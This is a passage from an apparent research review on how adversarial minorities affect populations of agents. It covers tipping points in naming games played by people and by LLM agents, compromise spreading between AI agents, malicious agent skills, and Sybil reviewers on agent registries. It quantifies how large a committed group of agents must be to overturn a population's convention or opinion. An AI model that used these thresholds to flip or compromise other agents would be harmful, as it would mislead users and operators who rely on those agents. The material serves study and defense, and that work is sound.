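Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, ran a similar game with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both partners the same face to name. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer but didn't know how many others were in the group. Once a group had settled on a name, a few confederates of the researchers began entering the same alternative.

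In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome. Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal.

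People held out longer than agents in the naming game, probably because they take more of their past interactions into account. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes a model in which each agent uses the name it heard most often in its last 12 interactions as a listener. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices.

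Suppose 10% of the agents are committed and everyone else still uses the old name. At any moment, only about one ordinary agent in 20,000 has heard the new name in more than half of its last 12 interactions. With 25% committed, about one in 70 has, and each of these agents then uses the new name too, so the others hear it more often. In simulations, the tipping point was a committed minority of 24.2%. It rose to 40% when agents remembered 100 interactions.

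### Language-model populations: from 2% to 67%

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Each population had 24 agents (48 for Llama 3), all running the same model. In each interaction, two agents picked one of two letters, such as Q and M, and each gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt told an agent to maximize its own points and listed its last five interactions (three for Llama 3). It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population.

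Each test of a convention started with a population whose members had seen only one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The convention counted as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again, which had to happen within 30 rounds for every model except Llama 3.

The smallest minority that succeeded was 2%, or one agent in a population of 48. Llama 2 populations required the largest group, a 67% majority. One letter was usually much easier to replace as the convention than the other. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

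Some of these figures are far below one third, and others are far above it. In a group of 48, an agreement protocol could protect a choice shared by all the honest members against 15 Byzantine members. Agents in the naming game lack this protection because each acts on a few recent encounters and they never pool what they have seen.

The range comes mostly from a preference for one letter rather than from memory length. With a memory of five interactions, the rule that Centola and colleagues used for people would put the tipping point at about 17%, whichever name the minority promotes. The preference can be hard to see in advance. A Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3% of the time by its third move.

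The bias appears in how agents react to conflicting experiences. An agent that played M while its partner played Q, and then played Q while its next partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A committed minority causes the same large number of these mismatches whichever letter it promotes. Because agents tend to resolve them by choosing M, the mismatches help a minority trying to replace Q and hinder one trying to replace M.

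### Predicting the critical fraction

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, turned this into a formula, using a simpler task with no payoffs and no memory. They showed one agent at a time the opinions of all the others on a two-sided question and asked which side it supported. Across nine models and 100 questions, the probability of choosing side A almost always followed the same curve:

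$$P(m)=\tfrac12\Big(\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\Big).$$

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias toward A. Both β and h can be estimated before any attack. Adding committed agents shifts the m that every agent sees, and the critical fraction is the share of committed agents at which the old majority can no longer sustain itself.

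The table shows this calculation for β = 2. It gives committed agents as a share of the whole population. De Marzo and colleagues divide by the number of ordinary agents instead, so their figures are somewhat higher.

| Chance that an agent picks the minority's side when opinions are evenly split | Committed share needed to flip the population |
|---|---|
| 69% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 40% | 22% |
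| 31% | 28% |

A moderate bias therefore changes the required size of the committed minority sevenfold. If agents pick the minority's side more than about 74% of the time in an even split, the population switches even without committed agents, as Llama 3.1 populations did in the letter game. The measured tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

The relevant bias is the one agents show in a group, which can depend on the group's size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify or reverse a model's individual bias, or create a new one. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen involved in the work, the population size at which one word became practically certain to win ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. A critical fraction measured with 24 agents may therefore be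 wrong for a population of 24,000.

Committed agents can also do harm without winning anyone over. In Dhayalkar's simulations, agents estimate the probability that a claim is true. Making up to 10% of them stubborn moved the average estimate by at most 0.15, but with one model it cut the share of populations that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7%. This may be because agents in these simulations can move partway toward a stubborn neighbor, while agents in the naming game eventually have to choose one name.

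### Where the committed agents sit

In all the language-model naming games above, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbors. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables extracted from four models in earlier work, which give the probability of each word after every possible recent history. They tested eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", with a committed minority trying to displace each word in turn.

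To find the critical fraction, the researchers started with a full consensus on one word, committed some share of the agents to the other word, and ran the simulation 200 times. If the population switched words in more than half of the runs, they tried a smaller share. Otherwise, they tried a larger one. They repeated this until they had narrowed the critical fraction to within one percentage point.

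The table shows the median critical fraction when the committed agents were placed at random. The "strong" word is the one the fully connected population tends to settle on by itself. In the uneven network, most agents have a few neighbors, but some have up to 100.

| Model | Word under attack | Everyone connected | Uneven network | Four neighbors each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | strong | 17% | 15% | 12% |
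| GPT-4o | weak | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | weak | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 44% | 37% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Limiting each agent to four neighbors made it easier to change the convention in GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations. It made Llama's strong words harder to replace, so sparse networks aren't always more vulnerable. Some results were far from the medians. Some Llama populations dropped their word with no committed agents, while in seven tests the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

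The committed agents' position had a more consistent effect. In every test, the critical fraction was lowest when they took the best-connected positions, higher when they were placed at random and highest when they took the least-connected positions. On the uneven network, the medians were 2.6%, 16% and 35%, respectively.

Most of this gap disappears if one counts interactions instead of agents. The simulation picks a random link at each step, so an agent's share of interactions is proportional to its number of neighbors. The best-connected agents, 2.6% of the population, had about 55 neighbors on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, and so fill about 16% of the places in all interactions. The least-connected 35% have about four neighbors each and also fill 16% to 17%. The attack seems to need roughly the same share of interactions whether the attackers have many neighbors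 or few. De Marzo and colleagues make a related point about their own populations, where a minority that produces more of what the others read has more influence than its size alone would give it.

Movement also makes an attack easier. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models ordinary agents that follow the majority of what they have recently seen around them, and committed agents that sometimes swap places with a neighbor. In many versions of the model, the committed agents' convention always took over if the simulation ran long enough, so a critical fraction for such a population has to be stated for a specific length of time.

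### After the minority leaves

In the naming game, a switch is permanent once no ordinary agent has the old name on its list, even if the committed agents are then removed. Populations of language models might drift back, because the models can still prefer the old option.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether committed agents could change the position of a population of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. When the population started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, it came to favor self-identification. The researchers then added 35 agents committed to biological sex classification, or 41% of the enlarged population. The other agents switched to that position and kept it after the committed agents left. In a second test, the researchers added 225 agents committed to non-renewable energy, or 82% of the total, but the population returned to favoring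 renewable energy after those agents left.

The same two numbers account for both outcomes. After the attackers leave, each agent sees a majority for the new opinion while its own bias pulls it back. If β is at most 1, the bias always wins. If β is greater than 1, the new majority can last as long as the bias is smaller than

$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}\;-\;\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}.$$

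For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, which corresponds to the 74% preference above. More than 60% of the questions fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a population stuck in this way "misaligned", but they mean only that it holds the opinion its members would otherwise reject, on questions that include cats versus dogs.

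In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) removed or replaced the committed agents in groups running Llama 3.1 8B, and the groups' average behavior returned toward its earlier level. This is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' results, in which Llama 3.1 8B populations also went back to their preferred side on the gender question, even when most agents started on the other side.

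### When a new convention lowers welfare

When two names are equally good, a group earns as much after switching as it did before. It loses money through mismatches along the way, and this loss can be larger when the minority fails to change the convention. With the payoffs from the experiment with people, if 20% of a group is committed to a new name and everyone else keeps the old one, an honest member matches 80% of its partners and averages 6 cents per interaction instead of 10, a loss of 40%. If the minority were large enough to win, the honest members would soon earn 10 cents again.

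A takeover does lasting harm only if the new convention is worse than the old one. In the supplementary materials, Centola and colleagues modeled agents that weigh how often they have heard each name against the reward for matching on it. A committed minority could still overturn a convention that gave twice the reward of its replacement. If agents remember 12 interactions, the model's rules imply that this takes a minority of about 43% of the population. The honest agents' reward then falls from 2 to 1 per interaction. It stays at 1 after the committed agents leave, because nobody hears the old name any more and an agent that returned to it alone would receive nothing.

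In the same model, a committed minority can also help the population. If the new convention is worth twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough to establish it, and everyone's payoff doubles. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a large laboratory study of people, notes that replacing a norm matters most for welfare when the existing norm is harmful.

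None of the naming-game experiments with language models gave one convention a higher payoff than the other, so the range from 2% to 67% describes how easily a convention changes, not how much welfare falls. The figures also don't transfer to a shared lake, where a 12-ton quota isn't self-enforcing because a fisher gains by breaking it alone. The stag hunt is closer to the naming game because hunting stag and hunting hare are both self-enforcing. But hunting stag has a much higher payoff, so committed hare hunters can do lasting damage.

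A group with a valuable convention could protect it with committed agents of its own. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* studies the naming game with two opposing committed groups. Once the group committed to the old option exceeds a critical size, adding agents committed to the new one shifts the population only gradually, with no sudden flip. But members of the two committed groups never agree with each other, so some interactions fail for as long as both groups remain.

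## Systems in use: correlated faults, spreading faults and false identities

File-sharing networks were among the first cooperative populations that researchers could observe in everyday use. On Gnutella, users' computers searched one another for music and other files and downloaded them directly. Sharing files used bandwidth and brought the sharer nothing in return.

### A network where most members gave nothing

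*Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) counted 33,335 hosts in 24 hours and found that 66% of them shared no files. Many of the others shared files that nobody seemed to want, and only about one host in eight answered any of the observed searches. Adar and Huberman warned that such systems might collapse. Gnutella kept working, but free riding increased. *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems* (Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee) reports 85% free riders in a one-week trace in 2004. The top 1% of hosts still served almost half of all files.

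Gnutella could withstand so many defectors because downloading a file doesn't use it up. A free rider takes only some of the sharers' bandwidth, whereas a fisher who takes 30 tons leaves 30 tons less for everyone else. The free riders were also rational rather than Byzantine agents in the BAR model's terms, and their computers still passed on other users' searches.

A search also succeeds if just one host within reach has the file. Suppose a search reaches 1,000 hosts, and 1% of those that share anything have a certain song. The chance of finding it is 97% with 66% free riders and 78% with 85%. If 10% of the sharers have the song, the search practically always succeeds in both cases. As free riding increases, rare files therefore become hard to find first, and the network declines gradually rather than collapsing. This fits *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005), which reports that the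 network's overall performance was getting worse. The models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* also predict that such networks can operate effectively despite heavy free riding, though with more free riding than is best for the group.

A deliberate attacker would have needed far fewer members. Telepolis, an online magazine, argued in reply to the 2000 study that file sharing was unlikely to collapse on its own, but that its dependence on a few hosts left it open to technical and legal attacks. The top 1% of sharing hosts, about 116 machines or 0.35% of the network, had supplied 47% of the answers. Shutting them down could have removed those answers, unless other hosts had the same files.

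### Robots that pay to report

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, used 24 small physical robots to test a defense against false reports. The robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. In different runs, 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the robots were Byzantine and always reported 0%.

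The robots kept their reports on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and a majority must approve. A program on the blockchain charged 40 tokens for each report. It discarded reports more than 20 percentage points away from the current estimate and averaged the rest. It then refunded the robots whose reports it had accepted and divided the other robots' tokens equally among them. If it rejected 3 of 16 reports, for example, the other 13 robots gained about 9 tokens each. Every robot also received free tokens at longer and longer intervals, enough to start reporting but not to pay for a long series of rejected reports.

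Even when nine robots, 37.5% of the swarm, were Byzantine, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, although the robots took longer to settle on an estimate. A plain average of all the reports would have been off by about 9 points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. The tests with physical robots had only five runs per setting.

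The swarm could exceed the classical one-third limit because its Byzantine robots sent false reports only about the floor and otherwise ran the blockchain software correctly. The design can't withstand a Byzantine majority, which could rewrite the shared record.

Cleverer lies would also have done more damage. When the estimate is 25%, the program rejects a report of 0% but accepts one of 6%. If nine liars reported 6%, and all robots reported equally often, the estimate would fall to about 18%. The program would then accept even reports of 0%. Strobel and colleagues recognize that liars could slowly shift the estimate this way, but they expect the honest majority to limit the effect. They suggest making robots commit to their reports before they can read one another's.

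### Counting adversaries among deployed AI agents

No published study appears to have measured what fraction of a deployed population of AI agents is adversarial, or how the honest members' welfare changes with that fraction. Studies from 2026 instead report the share of harmful posts, add-ons or accounts.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) and *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified content on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Three other studies looked for malicious "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks: *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) and *Context Matters* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a system of public registries on several blockchains where anyone can register an agent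 or rate someone else's.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments | 27.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Skills confirmed as malicious by their behavior | 0.16% |
| *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* | Skills classified as malicious | 8.8% |
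| *Context Matters* | Skills on one marketplace that failed a security scan | 16.7% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner |
| Xiong and colleagues | Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated false identities | 59.2% to 90.6%, depending on the blockchain |

The figures for skills differ so widely partly because the studies define "malicious" differently. A scanner may flag a harmless skill that requests broad permissions, and a test of behavior can miss a harmful skill.

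The share of harmful posts is also a poor guide to the share of harmful agents. In the analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 10 of the 30,528 Moltbook authors (0.03%) produced 20.5% of the harmful content. Harmful posts may also have disproportionate influence. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial posts on Moltbook drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. But Moltbook's agents have no common task or shared payoff, so there is no obvious measure of collective welfare that could collapse.

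The ERC-8004 registries are meant to show whom an agent can trust, and false reviewers can defeat that purpose. The table shows the effect of discarding every rating from a suspicious reviewer.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

BNB Smart Chain had the lowest share of flagged reviewers but lost far more of its ratings than Ethereum. It had only 76 reviewers, who submitted an average of 387 ratings each, compared with five each on Ethereum, so a few accounts could supply most of the ratings that others read. The percentages refer to the accounts that rate agents, not to the agents themselves, most of which were inactive. On each of the three blockchains, at most 15% of registered agents had a valid registration file that listed a service.

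### When agents fail together

A group of ten agents can reach agreement despite three Byzantine members, so it takes four to break the guarantee. If each agent fails with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others, four or more fail together with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{10-k}\approx 0.001,$$

or about once in a thousand cases. If all ten run the same model and always fail together, the probability is 0.05, or once in twenty. Each agent is as reliable as before, but the group loses its guarantee about 50 times as often.

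A modest correlation causes much of this damage. Suppose a shared fault disables all ten agents in 1% of cases, and independent faults bring each agent's total failure rate to the same 5%. Four or more agents then fail together in about 1% of cases, ten times as often as they would if all faults were independent.

Adding more copies doesn't help when they always fail together. The chance that 34 or more of 100 such agents fail at once is still one in twenty, the same as for a single agent. If the agents failed independently, it would be less than one in a billion billion.

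Using different models helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose copies of the same model always fail together, while different models fail independently. If three models run four, three and three of the ten agents, the failure of the first model alone exceeds the limit. The group then loses its guarantee in 5.2% of cases, slightly more often than with a single model. If four models run three, three, two and two agents, the group can tolerate the failure of any one model. It loses its guarantee only when at least two fail at once, which happens in 1.4% of cases. The classical requirement of 3f + 1 members therefore applies to models too, and tolerating one faulty model takes at least four.

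When all the agents make the same mistake, an agreement protocol will produce a unanimous wrong answer, which may give no sign of the error.

Agents that run different models can still share other components. Moltbook agents, for example, download an instruction file from the same server every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the agents' behavior before and after changes to the platform's instructions. After new limits on recently registered agents, their average first-day activity fell by 88%. After a redesign of the instruction file around March 1, 2026, daily posts fell by 48%. A harmful change to the same file could reach much of the population just as quickly.

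Moltbook's database was another shared weakness. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that it was unsecured and outsiders could post as any agent. While this lasted, an attacker could impersonate the whole population, whatever models the agents ran.

### When a compromise spreads

A compromise that spreads from agent to agent can push a group past its threshold while the group is working. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that such a compromise can start in one agent and take over an entire pipeline, because agents trust messages from their peers.

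A simple model from epidemiology shows what determines the outcome. Let x be the compromised share of a large population in which any agent can contact any other. Each compromised agent passes the compromise on at rate b, but only contacts with healthy agents count. Operators repair compromised agents at rate r, and repaired agents can be compromised again. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=b\,x(1-x)-r\,x.$$

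If b is no greater than r, the compromise dies out. Otherwise, the share of compromised agents settles at 1 − r/b. The table shows the result when b is one per day.

| Average time until repair | Share compromised in the long run |
|---|---|
| 18 hours | 0% |
| 30 hours | 20% |
| 36 hours | 33% |
| 48 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 75% |

The starting share affects only how long this takes. With repairs after 48 hours, a population that starts with 1% of its agents compromised passes one third after about nine days. Starting with 0.1% delays this by less than five days. With repairs after 18 hours, the compromise dies out even if it starts with 30% of the agents. A group that starts far below its threshold can therefore be less safe than one that starts just below it but repairs agents faster.

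Highly connected agents make a compromise harder to eliminate, because they are exposed more often and pass it on to more agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that engagement on Moltbook is concentrated in such hubs. In epidemic theory, an infection can persist in a very large network of this kind however slowly it spreads. The paper predicts from the network's shape that false information could persist on Moltbook and reach all its agents, but it did not track a compromise as it spread.

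Nobody seems to have measured b in a deployed population. *When Agents Talk* leaves open how harmful instructions spread between agents and when agents act on them. The *Systematic Survey* found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

There is some evidence on whether platforms can repair these faults. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all Moltbook comments, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* had confirmed and reported, but agents that had already installed a skill may still have it. Central control can speed up repairs, since an update to Moltbook's instruction file reaches agents as quickly as a harmful change would.

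### When one attacker has many identities

A rule that tolerates a third of the members being adversarial is useless if one attacker can join under as many identities as it likes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem and showed why a group without a trusted authority can hardly avoid it.

Suppose each adversary presents g identities and each honest agent presents one. The false identities stay below one third of the total only if adversaries make up less than 1/(2g + 1) of the real agents. This limit is 33% for g = 1, 4.8% for g = 10 and 0.5% for g = 100. Under Douceur's simpler and more cautious rule, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of false identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of adversaries, which is 3.3% for φ = 1/3 and g = 10.

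Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to only about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per account. Anyone could have registered more with a simple program. If each adversary had 88 identities, the limit would be 0.6% of real participants. The platform did not cap the number of identities per adversary, so no percentage would have been safe.

Without an authority, a group can ask each identity to prove that it has resources of its own, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a computer a certain time. Douceur proved that this restores a bound only under demanding conditions:

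- All participants must have similar resources. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members.
- The group must test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, one computer can pass the test for one identity after another.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of adversaries. Otherwise, the adversaries can admit as many false members as they like.

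Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. The alternative is certification, where a trusted authority gives each participant exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification could eliminate Sybil attacks, but Douceur didn't explain how the authority would prevent anyone from getting two identities. The authority also becomes a shared point of failure. The problem didn't arise in the robot swarm because its membership was fixed. In an open swarm, a robot with a hundred identities could collect a hundred token allowances.

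Charging for each identity can also limit an attacker, but only if the price is high enough. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. An attacker facing 1,000 honest reviewers needs 500 identities to make up a third of the total. At 0.27 cents each, they would cost $1.35. Requiring a $100 deposit per identity would raise that to $50,000, but the honest reviewers would together have to deposit $100,000. This limit depends on the attacker's budget and potential gain, so it can't be stated as a percentage of the population.

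The ERC-8004 registries are vulnerable even to a single false identity, because their built-in score is a plain average and ratings can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one extreme rating could reduce its score to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but not an attack in which most reviewers are false. The designers of ERC-8004 expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers didn't exist yet.

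*AgentValve* (2026), a proposed system for authorizing payments between agents, limits an attacker's influence instead of the number of its identities. Honest agents decide how much trust to extend to others, and an attacker's identities, however many there are, can together draw only on the trust that reaches them from honest agents. If honest agents extend a total of $200 in trust to ten false identities, the limit stays at $200 even if the attacker creates another thousand and they all vouch for one another. The limit is low only if honest agents are cautious about extending trust.
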